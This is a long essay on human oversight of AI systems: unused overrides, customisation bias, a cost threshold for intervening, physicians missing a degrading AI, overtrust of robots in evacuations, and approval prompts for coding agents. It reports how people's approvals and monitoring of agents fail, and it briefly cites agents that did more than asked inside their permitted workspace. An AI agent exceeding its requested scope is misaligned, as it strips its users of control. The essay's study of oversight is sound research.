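In the second round of the fourth experiment, people who chose their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles, those who accepted the model's by 18.2, and those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles by 17.9. Combine these errors with the shares from the first experiment. If 32% use an unchangeable model, the group's average error is about 22.5. If 76% use an adjustable one, it is about 19.5. Almost all the improvement comes from the extra users. Adjusting could even have raised the error of the model's users from 18.2 to about 21.8 before the group lost out. (This is only a rough illustration, since it mixes two experiments and people chose their own methods.)

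The case for offering a control changes if people would have used the system anyway. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment of this kind in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs. In 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict other people's results in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from another person or from the statistical model that Dietvorst and colleagues had built. The researchers had picked human estimates that nearly matched the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

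The students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate as it stood, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. The rise was much larger in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, but their participants were choosing between the model and their own judgment, while the students were choosing between the model and an equally good human adviser.

The students who could adjust the estimates were more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Switching to the model did not offset this loss because both sources of advice were equally good. Sele and Chugunova also found that students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors, which a person in the loop is supposed to catch, than estimates with small ones. When they did adjust estimates with large errors, they tended to change them by less.

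Someone deciding whether to add an override therefore needs to know what people would do without it. If they would ignore a good system, even a control they use badly may improve results. Where an employer already requires them to follow the system, as with the sepsis protocols, the control cannot increase use and is worth adding only if it helps them catch errors.

### Customisation bias

The students in Sele and Chugunova's study could change the result. Solomon (2015), in *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, tested what happens when people only believe they have shaped a system. He had 168 people predict the scores of 12 past baseball games from team statistics, with the team names hidden. A decision aid recommended a score for each game. Solomon had fixed the recommendations in advance so that eight were exactly right and four had the wrong winner.

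One group could customise the aid before each recommendation by choosing up to five statistics for it to emphasise, such as home runs. In Herrmann's scheme, this would be a change to the system's rules, but the choices had no effect. Solomon gave each person in the other group the settings of an earlier participant who had similar opinions about which statistics mattered. Both groups then entered their own predictions and could ignore the aid.

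People who thought they had customised the aid picked the same winner as the aid about 7 percentage points more often than the other group, though the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points. They rejected good advice slightly less often and accepted poor advice slightly more often. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the two groups' total scores did not differ significantly. Solomon calls this greater tendency to agree with the aid customisation bias.

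The effect does not seem to come from people overrating a system they helped to set up. Solomon asked participants before each recommendation how well they expected the aid to do, and the two groups gave nearly the same answers. Afterwards, the customisers said the aid had mattered more to their decisions, but they did not rate it as significantly more accurate. As in Dietvorst and colleagues' first three experiments, measuring trust by asking people how good the system is would not have revealed the effect.

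Solomon ran the customising group first and the other group second, so he did not assign people strictly at random, though he found no meaningful differences between them at the start. A later experiment makes the result more convincing. There he used an aid that recommended exercise activities, and the users' settings really did affect what it recommended. People who had customised it again agreed with it more than people who received advice of similar quality without customising. (Participants with no aid at all chose just as well as those who had one.)

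Solomon also recounts a 1994 experiment with financial forecasting software, in which people who could adjust the inputs were more confident than people using a locked version, but forecast no better. Other researchers repeated that result in 1998 with users who had helped to build the forecasting model. The pattern therefore predates modern AI and doesn't depend on anything peculiar to it.

### How a control could produce trust

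One explanation for these findings is the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. People who feel in charge of a result may feel better about the system that helped produce it. Solomon's participants felt 2.3 points more in control, on a seven-point scale, when they customised the aid. They also agreed with it more, but he did not test whether feeling in control caused the agreement.

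*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) measured participants' sense of agency without asking them about it. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and pressed a key to avoid it. In some trials they chose the key, and in others they had to press the one the computer selected. A sound followed the key press, and participants estimated the delay between the two. People tend to perceive a shorter gap between an action and its effect when the action was voluntary, so researchers treat underestimates as a sign of agency.

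Agency fell as the computer became more reliable while acceptance rose, which is the opposite of what we would expect if agency led people to accept a system. The 34 people in the analysis underestimated the delay by an average of 159 milliseconds with the least reliable computer and 127 with the most reliable one, but their ratings of its usefulness rose from 45 to 67. Vantrepotte and colleagues think that people put more effort into the task when the help was poor, and that the time estimates reflected this effort.

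Free choice also did not produce more agency by this measure. The underestimate was larger when the computer chose the key (151 milliseconds, compared with 137), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In an earlier flight-simulator experiment, by contrast, pilots' sense of agency fell as automation increased. These results don't rule out an effect of agency on trust, particularly since the dot experiment had no override and the time estimates are an indirect measure, but they do make agency a poor substitute for a direct measure of trust. A feeling of control is also a poor guide to actual control. Solomon cites experiments in which people overestimated their influence when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot.

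A control could also make people more willing to rely on a system by limiting what they stand to lose. It is reasonable to let a system you doubt start work if you can stop it before it does any damage. This must matter in some settings, but it can't explain much in these experiments. The 2-percentile adjustment could save participants 10 cents at most, yet it was nearly as attractive as the larger ones. In Solomon's baseball experiment, both groups were completely free to ignore the aid, so they had the same protection, but the customisers still agreed with it more. A better test would put something valuable at risk, such as a file that the system could delete.

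People might also infer from the presence of an override that the system's designers expect errors. Some users will take that as a warning and others as a sign that the designers are honest, so the effect on trust could go either way. If Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had taken the option to adjust as a warning, they should have expected larger errors from the model. In the first three experiments, their estimates of its error did not differ notably between the groups. But everybody already knew the model's average error, so they had little to learn from the option to adjust. A passenger may learn much more from a stop button in a driverless car, because she probably doesn't know how often the car fails.

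People may learn more about a system from using a control than from just having one, since they see the system's mistakes when they correct it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) found in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* that giving corrective feedback lowered trust when the answers were objectively right or wrong.

Solomon's results could also be explained by people's tendency to go along with something they have put work into. He cites research showing that buyers value products more when they have helped to make them. He also suggests that customising may tire people, so they accept the recommendation to avoid further thought. He tested neither idea. If fatigue is the cause, a control that takes more effort to use could lead people to agree with the system more, for reasons that have little to do with trust.

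### When added trust is warranted

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By this standard, trust that comes only from the presence of a control is unwarranted even if the system is trustworthy, because the person would have trusted an untrustworthy one just as much. An experimenter could test for this by giving people the same control on an accurate system and an inaccurate one. If trust rises equally for both, the control is producing it.

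Whether such trust does harm depends on how often the system is right. Suppose that a control makes people accept its yes-or-no answers more often, by the same amount $r$ for right and wrong answers, and that a share $p$ of the answers are right. The resulting change in the share of correct decisions is

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,r = (2p-1)\,r$$

Solomon's aid predicted the right winner in two thirds of the games. If people had agreed with it 7 percentage points more often, whether its advice was good or poor, they would have picked about 2.3 more winners per 100 games, too few for his experiment to detect reliably. With an aid that was right only a third of the time, they would have picked about 2.3 fewer. The customising group would have had no warning of this, because they would have felt just as much in control.

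This makes the fourth experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues look less encouraging. People who could adjust the model were more tolerant of its errors, which the researchers count as a benefit. It is one when the model beats human forecasters, but the same tolerance would keep people relying on a model that had begun to fail. It's hard to see how a designer could make people more tolerant of a good model's errors without risking this.

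A control can also justify added trust by improving the results, but that trust belongs to the combination of the system, the control and the person using it. The person has to catch errors that the system misses, which Sele and Chugunova's students did not do. People do better when they know something the system doesn't. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to computer forecasts reduced the error, while their small ones did not help. A cap on the size of adjustments would have blocked the useful ones. Capping therefore makes sense when people have the same information as the model, like the students predicting test scores, but could be dangerous when the user is a nurse who has just examined the patient.

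Using some controls also gives people evidence about the system. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, a spreadsheet agent whose users can inspect, question and redirect its work at each step instead of judging the finished sheet. Its designers argue that this lets users base their trust on how the agent works. That seems right in principle, but any gain may come entirely from seeing the steps, not from being able to change them.

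An undo button gives its user no evidence that a record is correct. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) warns that a system which records when someone gets out their medicine may lead people to assume the person took it. A patient who knows she left the pill on the table can undo the entry. Her daughter, checking the record from another city, can't tell that the entry is wrong, so the undo button gives her no reason to trust the record.

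## Why people consider intervening and then do not

The daughter checking the medication record won't use the undo button because she has no reason to suspect the entry. Melissa Beebe, the oncology nurse, was sure that her patient's sepsis alert was wrong, but she needed a physician's approval to override it. If Beebe followed the protocol anyway, a log of overrides would contain no entry for either woman.

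To override a system, a person has to notice that something may be wrong, doubt the system's output, believe that she has a better answer, decide that acting is worth the trouble, and act in time. She can stop at any of these steps, and making the control easier to use mainly helps with the last two.

| Step | What can end the process here | Would an easier control help? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The operator is looking elsewhere, or the output looks normal | Not directly |
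| Doubting | She explains the oddity away, or remembers that the system is usually right | Not directly |
| Judging herself better | She has no answer of her own, or has lost confidence in it | Rarely |
| Deciding to act | Effort, blame or a poor chance of success outweighs the benefit | Yes |
| Acting | The control is slow, out of reach or blocked | Yes |

An unused override is a case in which the operator considered intervening and could have, but did not. The daughter's case does not qualify because she never considered intervening. Beebe's case is less clear because she wanted to intervene, but whether she could have depends on how hard it was to find a physician who would agree.

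### A threshold for acting

A short calculation shows why people can doubt a system and still have good reason to leave it alone. Let $p$ be the operator's belief that the AI is wrong in this case. Overriding a wrong decision avoids a loss $L$, but only with probability $q$, the chance that the intervention works in time. Overriding a right decision causes a loss $W$. Either way, intervening costs $c$ in effort, delay or argument. The average gain from intervening is therefore

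$$p\,qL - (1-p)\,W - c$$

and it is positive when

$$p > \frac{c + W}{qL + W}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is how strongly the operator must doubt the AI before acting makes sense. The table uses invented numbers throughout, with $L$ set to 100 and $W$ to 20.

| Control | Cost $c$ | Chance of success $q$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Easy | 2 | 0.9 | 20% |
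| Laborious | 35 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Laborious and slow | 35 | 0.5 | 79% |
| Laborious and nearly hopeless | 35 | 0.3 | Over 100% |

An operator who thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI is wrong will override it if the control is easy to use, but will leave a laborious control unused despite having the same doubt. In the last row, intervening isn't worthwhile even for somebody who is certain that the AI is wrong, because the effort outweighs the expected benefit.

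Leaving an override unused is sometimes the right choice. An operator who sees a 10% chance that a decision is wrong should let it stand even if overriding takes no effort, because she would usually be replacing a right answer. Making the control easier to use can turn doubt into intervention only when the doubt falls between the two thresholds, here 20% and 50%.

The calculation also assumes that one person bears all the consequences, which is rarely true at work. A nurse has to endure an argument with a colleague herself, while most of the harm from a wrong treatment falls on the patient. Suppose she gives the patient's losses, $L$ and $W$, half their true weight. Her threshold for intervening then rises from 20% to 22% with the easy control, but from 50% to 82% with the laborious one. The decision to intervene therefore depends much less on the user's conscientiousness when the control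 is easy to use.

### Failing to notice

None of this matters if $p$ never rises. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, 48 physicians worked through four blocks of diagnostic cases while the AI advising them became less reliable. Half had the AI's recommendation from the start of each case. The other half judged each case alone, then saw the recommendation and judged again.

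Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) reported that the system had been getting worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%). Some of the additional 12 may have noticed the decline but not thought it worth mentioning, and the question may have suggested the decline to others.

In this trial, judging first apparently did not help physicians notice the decline, even though a physician who has already reached an answer can see every disagreement. Three physicians in each group mentioned the decline unprompted. When asked, eight of the 24 who had judged first said they had noticed it, compared with ten of the 24 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

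Something did register with them, though. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 between the first block and the last, with no significant difference between the groups. Confidence in the final diagnosis fell from 3.39 to 3.04. The physicians who judged first also became less confident in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's, although those answers did not get worse. They seem to have responded to a failing machine partly by doubting themselves. (Both groups had the failing system, so tiredness may explain some of the decline.)

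The question in the trial was about a trend, and a physician could reject several bad recommendations without realising that they were becoming more common. But missing the trend still matters for later cases. Suppose an AI's error rate has risen from 5% to 40% and the operator still believes it is 10%. With the easy control in the table, she should now override whenever she has nothing else to go on. Because she believes the rate is 10%, she never will, and moving the button closer to her hand would not change that.

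### Doubting the case at hand

Telling operators how often the system is wrong is less useful than it sounds. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study in which 272 people made decisions with an AI whose performance the researchers communicated in one of five ways. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had done on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

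The threshold may explain this. If an operator knows only that the AI is right 85% of the time, her doubt is 15% in every case. This is below the easy control's threshold of 20%, so she never overrides. But the same overall accuracy could come from an AI that is wrong on 5% of routine cases and 45% of cases like the one in front of her. If she knows this, she can leave the routine cases alone and step in on the others.

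Checking whether the AI is wrong in a particular case usually takes effort, and people may decide the effort isn't worthwhile. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that over-reliance is often a choice of this kind, in which people weigh the effort of doing or checking the task against the rewards for getting it right, though not always consciously. Somebody is unlikely to send an auto-generated reply to an important email from their boss without checking it, because a mistake would be embarrassing and reading the reply takes a few seconds.

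In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI, which sometimes explained its answer. The explanations did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes but did in harder ones, because checking the explanation had become much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance further, and so did paying people more for a correct answer. The last experiment measured how much money explanations were worth to people. People valued them more when they were easier to follow or the maze was harder.

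These results support the general idea behind the threshold, since both effort and stakes changed what people did. But the effort was in checking the answer, not operating a control. Participants who accepted a wrong exit without looking skipped the step at which they might have considered an override, so they are not examples of people who considered one and then decided against it.

The two kinds of effort are connected, however. Suppose that checking costs $k$ and tells the operator for certain whether the AI is wrong. If her doubt is too weak for her to override without checking, a check pays when

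$$p\,(qL - c) > k$$

because she gains only if she finds an error and then succeeds in correcting it. With a doubt of 5% and the same invented numbers as before, she should spend up to 4.4 on checking if the control is easy, 2.75 if it is laborious, and only 0.75 if it is laborious and slow. There is little point in looking for errors that you can't do much about. A bad control can therefore cause failures to notice, and an investigator who finds that nobody noticed a problem should also ask what anybody could have done about it.

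Designers can force people to think harder, for example by making them wait before they see an AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers but also on its right ones, so people did no better than those without any AI. The measures seem to have made people doubt the AI's answers in general, when they needed to doubt the wrong ones more. Participants also did best in the conditions they trusted and preferred least, so a designer who relied on user ratings would probably have removed the most effective measures.

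### Believing that one can do better

An operator who is sure that the AI is wrong may still not know the right answer. Rejecting the AI's answer in a yes-or-no decision leaves only one alternative, but a doctor who rejects one diagnosis still has dozens of others to choose from, and if she chooses badly, the override achieves nothing. In the threshold model, not knowing which alternative is right lowers $q$.

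*Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (Lee and Moray, 1994) is the classic study of this step. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. They tended to use the automatic controllers when their trust in them exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and to work by hand when the reverse was true. Low trust alone did not predict that someone would take over, because people who distrusted the automation but had even less confidence in themselves tended to leave it running.

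This makes the loss of confidence in the physician trial more worrying. If a failing AI lowers both people's trust in it and their confidence in themselves, the balance between the two may hardly change. The physicians could have felt steadily worse about their work without becoming more inclined to overrule the AI.

Experience gives some protection against following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

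| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those cases right. The figures don't show why. Some may have missed the abnormality because the suggestion steered their attention, and others may have seen it and assumed that the AI knew better. Wrong suggestions were also unusually common and came after a run of correct ones, so the percentages may not apply in a hospital.

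### Reluctance to switch

Lee and Moray found that operators were reluctant to switch between manual and automatic control. A small change in how operators compared themselves with the machine was often not enough to make them switch.

The threshold model can produce this pattern if handing control back also carries a penalty. If the penalty for switching in either direction is 15 and the other invented numbers stay the same, an operator with the plant in automatic mode takes over only when her doubt exceeds about 32%. If she is already in manual mode, she returns to automatic only when her doubt falls below about 5%. Between those levels, she stays in her current mode. Two equally competent operators with the same 20% doubt could therefore behave in opposite ways because one started the shift in manual mode and the other in automatic.

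Players in a recent chess experiment could change how they shared control with an AI with almost no effort. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) paired each of eight members of a local chess club, from novices to strong club players, with an AI of intermediate strength. Before every move, the player chose between two modes. In "brain" mode, the player named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the AI decided where to move it. In "hand" mode, the AI named the piece and the player decided where to move it.

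After the researchers removed opening moves and positions that were already won or lost, 381 choices remained. Players changed modes in 133 of them (35%). They used the two modes almost equally often overall, so choosing at random would have meant changing about half the time. This looks like a milder form of the reluctance that Lee and Moray saw, and effort can't explain much of it, because players had to choose a mode on every turn. But a player may have had a favourite mode, or a good reason to keep the same one for several moves.

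Players looked over more of the board before they switched, with the vertical spread of their gaze averaging 697 pixels before a switch and 620 otherwise. This fits the researchers' idea that people deliberate more when they are about to switch. With only eight players, though, one or two who both scanned the board widely and switched often could have produced much of the difference. In interviews after the game, players explained their choices by the AI's apparent ability, the complexity of the decision and how much control they would have. The threshold accounts for the first reason directly and the second in part, but not for the third, a wish for control for its own sake.

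Neither mode let players cancel a bad move by the AI, so the study is more about dividing work with an AI than overriding it. Its results still suggest that people won't adjust every time their doubts change, even when switching carries no penalty.

### Blame, deference and habit

How much a person stands to lose by overriding an AI often depends on what other people will think of the override. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who do so could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who expects this will add the possible lawsuit to $W$, the loss from overriding a correct AI. If that raises $W$ from 20 to 60, the threshold for the easy control rises from 20% to 41%, even though the patient's interests and the control have not changed.

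Blame can also encourage intervention. If the doctor expects equally harsh treatment for following bad advice, $L$ rises too, and with $L$ at 200 her threshold drops back to 26%. A difference between the two kinds of blame distorts the decision. A workplace creates a similar, smaller imbalance when it requires a written reason for each override but none for following the advice.

Deference can stop people from intervening by changing their minds about whether they should, rather than by making it harder to act. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which people decided whether ambiguous images showed enemy combatants or civilians, and a robot then gave its opinion. According to a summary by UC Merced, the researchers' university (*Study*, 2024), about two thirds of participants changed their minds when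 the robot disagreed with them. The robot's advice was random, and participants had been warned that its abilities were limited and that it could be wrong.

These people had an answer and knew that the robot disagreed, but they changed their answer anyway. Some of this may have been sensible, since the images were hard to judge and nobody had told them that the advice was worthless. When people are very unsure of an answer, a second opinion that is right even slightly more often than chance can justify changing it. But if two thirds of people change their answer to follow random advice, asking them to decide first doesn't guarantee that they will keep a correct decision.

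Participants trusted a physically present robot no more than one on a screen. They trusted a very humanlike virtual robot only a little more than the least humanlike one.

Someone who has clicked "approve" on a hundred harmless requests may approve the next one out of habit, without forming any belief about whether it is wrong. Lowering the threshold for intervening won't affect her, because she never compares anything with it. An observer can't distinguish her from someone who weighed the request and decided to let it through.

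### Following a robot past the exit

In a virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced, and published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, about 300 students toured a building with a robot guide that took two wrong turns and admitted both. Then a fire or a shooting broke out, and the robot told them to follow it. According to *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, 59% followed it towards the flames or gunfire, past safe exits or places to hide.

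The researchers worked to make the danger feel real. Students in the fire scenario smelled smoke from a device around their necks and felt hot air from a heater. Those in the shooting scenario heard recordings of screams and breaking glass. When the robot switched itself off and gave no guidance, every participant fled to safety or hid.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) filled a real building with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarms. All 26 participants followed a robot, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes before. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered several explanations other than overtrust. Participants may have sensed that they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or assumed that they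 had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

The virtual-reality method deals with the last of these quite well. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version, built around a shooting. The robot first shows participants around a peaceful building, reminds them that they can go wherever they like, and explains that they can leave through any visible exit at any time. They explore for two minutes while it follows them. When the shooting starts in the next building, other people flee through nearby exits in full view, while the robot heads for a distant exit near the gunman.

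Participants in that situation know that the robot makes mistakes and that they are free to leave it. Walking to a nearby exit takes no more effort than following the robot to a distant one. Suppose that following a wrong robot does 100 units of harm, leaving a right one does 5, and escaping alone works nine times in ten. If leaving takes no extra effort, it is the better choice once the chance that the robot is wrong exceeds about 5%. Two mistakes within a few minutes should have raised most people's doubts above that. If the danger felt at all real to them, the participants who followed the robot were probably not making this kind of calculation.

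More participants followed the robot when it was humanoid (69%) than when it was less humanlike (49%), and those who had liked it beforehand were more likely to follow it. They may have found it harder to abandon something that felt like a companion. This seems more likely than that they thought a humanoid robot was more capable, since it had made the same kind of mistakes in front of them.

Still, not all of the 59% necessarily recognised the danger and failed to act. A participant watching the robot may walk past an exit without seeing it. Everyone found safety when the robot was off, but this shows only that people could find it when nothing was competing for their attention. The researchers' explanation covers both possibilities, since they think extreme stress narrows what people see and consider and also strengthens the urge to depend on others.

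An override button would therefore have been little use to people in either study, but for different reasons. Most of the physicians did not realise that their system was deteriorating, and would have needed a signal that it was. The evacuees had already seen their robot fail. In the 2016 study, people declined to follow the robot only when it made mistakes during the emergency itself, and some followed it even then. This fits Wang's finding that people use evidence about the present kind of case better than a general warning. It also suggests a different safeguard for the evacuees, in which the robot shuts itself down when it is lost.

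### Measuring unused overrides

Logs do not record when someone considers an override but does not use it, and few experiments on the accessibility of controls have tried to count these cases. Researchers can do so in several ways, each of which measures something slightly different.

One way to find cases where people considered overriding an AI but did not is to have them decide before and after they see its answer, as Schemmer and colleagues did. Someone who switches to the AI's answer may still doubt it, or she may have been persuaded. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking her, when she accepts the answer, how likely she thinks it is to be wrong. If she says 40% and would have lost little by overriding, she chose not to override despite her doubt, whereas if she says 2%, she has changed her mind.

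Researchers can also watch what people do before they decide. Software can record when someone opens an override menu and closes it again, or moves the cursor to the stop button and then away. The virtual reality system used by Holbrook and colleagues tracks whether participants see the exits and how long they look at the robot, which could separate people who missed an exit from those who saw it and walked on. These signs need testing before anyone relies on them. Nargund and colleagues combined gaze, facial expression and the state of the game to predict when chess players would switch modes, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

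Randomly varying how much effort a control takes lets researchers estimate how many overrides that effort prevents, without knowing what people were thinking. Suppose that one group has an easy control and overrides the AI in 20 of 100 cases, while a comparable group with a laborious control does so in 12. The extra effort has then prevented about eight overrides per 100 cases. Some of those eight may be errors that the second group never looked for, because correcting them would have been too much trouble. Asking a random part of each group about their doubts would show in how many of the eight people considered overriding the AI but did not.

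Surveying people is much easier, but their answers can mislead in more than one way. In the physician trial, the share who reported noticing the decline tripled when the question became more direct. Wang's participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better, so a survey would have missed the improvement. Before the chess games, eight players said which role they would prefer with partners of different strengths, but only three then behaved accordingly.

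Outcomes also affect how people remember their own attitudes. Chess players who won gave their AI partner an average trust score of 3.53 out of 6, while those who drew gave the same partner 1.77, though it may have played worse in the drawn games. After an accident, an operator who had doubts but did nothing has a reason to keep quiet about them, and another may sincerely remember doubts she never had. The best time to ask about doubts is before anyone knows the outcome. Asking can itself make people suspicious, so researchers should ask in only some cases and check whether overrides are more common in those cases.

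## Approving an AI agent's actions and interrupting it

An AI agent is a system that acts through software tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending email. To fix a failing test, a coding agent might run the tests, change a file and run the tests again. Its operator can supervise this work mainly by approving the agent's actions or by interrupting it. These correspond to the approval and interruption modes that Qin and colleagues proposed for robots.

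If the agent needs approval, the software holds each action back and asks the operator for permission with an approval prompt. If the operator refuses, the agent tries something else or waits for instructions.

If the agent runs freely, it carries out one action after another while a log of its work scrolls past. The operator can stop it at any moment, type a correction and let it continue.

| | Approval before each action | Free running with interruption |
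|---|---|---|
| Decisions the operator must make | One for every prompt | None |
| When she can intervene | Before the action | During or after it |
| What she sees | One proposed action | A stream of actions and their results |
| Typical failure | Approving without reading | Not watching, or stopping the agent too late |

The number of decisions left to the user can vary greatly with the approval method. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work without asking. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. When a second AI agent reviewed them instead, three led to a question for the user.

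Interruption works best when damage builds up slowly or somebody can undo it. Stopping an agent doesn't recall an email it has already sent, so a person has to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them. Anthropic estimates in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. If the same share applied to OpenAI's example, about 80 of the 10,000 actions would be irreversible, and manual approval would have required people to review about nine times as many.

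### What an approval prompt shows

Approving an action in advance helps only if the operator can tell what the action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, found that the rarest types of approval request give users the most informative displays. Users may see a plain-language plan before a large task or a comparison of a file's old and new versions before an edit, but the routine prompt shows a raw command on a single line.

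*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents working with users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt contained too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run the script setup.py authorises whatever the script contains.

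An approval prompt can describe one action clearly and still mislead the user, because a series of permitted actions may add up to something they would have refused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes a screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described a related problem, in which their agents stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more there than asked.

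Some companies let people do more than accept or refuse an agent's action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back so that a person can change its details or add context, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This helps when someone agrees with the action but wants to change a detail, such as the recipient. Editing an action takes more thought than clicking to accept or refuse it, so this option suits a few important actions better than hundreds of routine ones.

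### How supervision changes with experience

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic counts a turn from when Claude starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason, and these were the most common.

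| Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% |
| Their requirements had changed | 5% |

Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently: they let it work and step in when something needs redirecting. That is a reasonable reading, but interruptions could rise without anyone supervising more closely. Suppose two users each object to ten of an agent's actions. The first uses approval prompts, refuses seven of the actions there and interrupts the other three. The second has switched the prompts off and interrupts all ten, more than three times as many, though both users have caught the same number of mistakes.

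Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who dislike the product may also leave long before their 750th session, so those who remain may have been more comfortable with automation from the start. Only the first two reasons in the table, which together account for 49% of interruptions, suggest that something had gone wrong. Users also stopped Claude for reasons other than correcting it, such as being able to finish the job themselves.

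The study therefore shows that supervision changes, but not that it improves. To judge whether it improves, researchers would need to know what share of harmful or unwanted actions people stop under each arrangement. They can't tell from the number of interventions whether people made the right ones, which is also true of overrides in general.

An agent is also harder to supervise when it runs for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a person can easily watch. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will read a log for that long. On such tasks, the user may depend on the agent to stop by itself. Claude paused for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic adds that Claude may not pause at the right moments.

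Software is also unusually easy to supervise in this way, because users can test the result before they release it. Anthropic expects the shift from approving actions to monitoring them to be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

Six months later, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that over one week the command-line version of Amazon's coding tool Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests.

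These approval rates don't prove that people were careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 98% were harmless. They also don't prove that people trusted the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* attributes repeated approval partly to habit, fatigue and the need to keep work moving.

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its requests to approve individual actions. They may well have read the plans more closely, but a plan also contains much more to disagree with. A user who rejects a plan may prefer a different method, whereas most commands are routine steps in work the user has already asked for. A fairer test of whether users review plans more closely would put the same bad step in a plan for half the users and in a command prompt for the rest.

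Anthropic ran an experiment on approval prompts with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. The researchers also gave the same commands to the automated check that Anthropic wanted to use in place of most prompts.

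| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the check. If either the testers or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the check alone.

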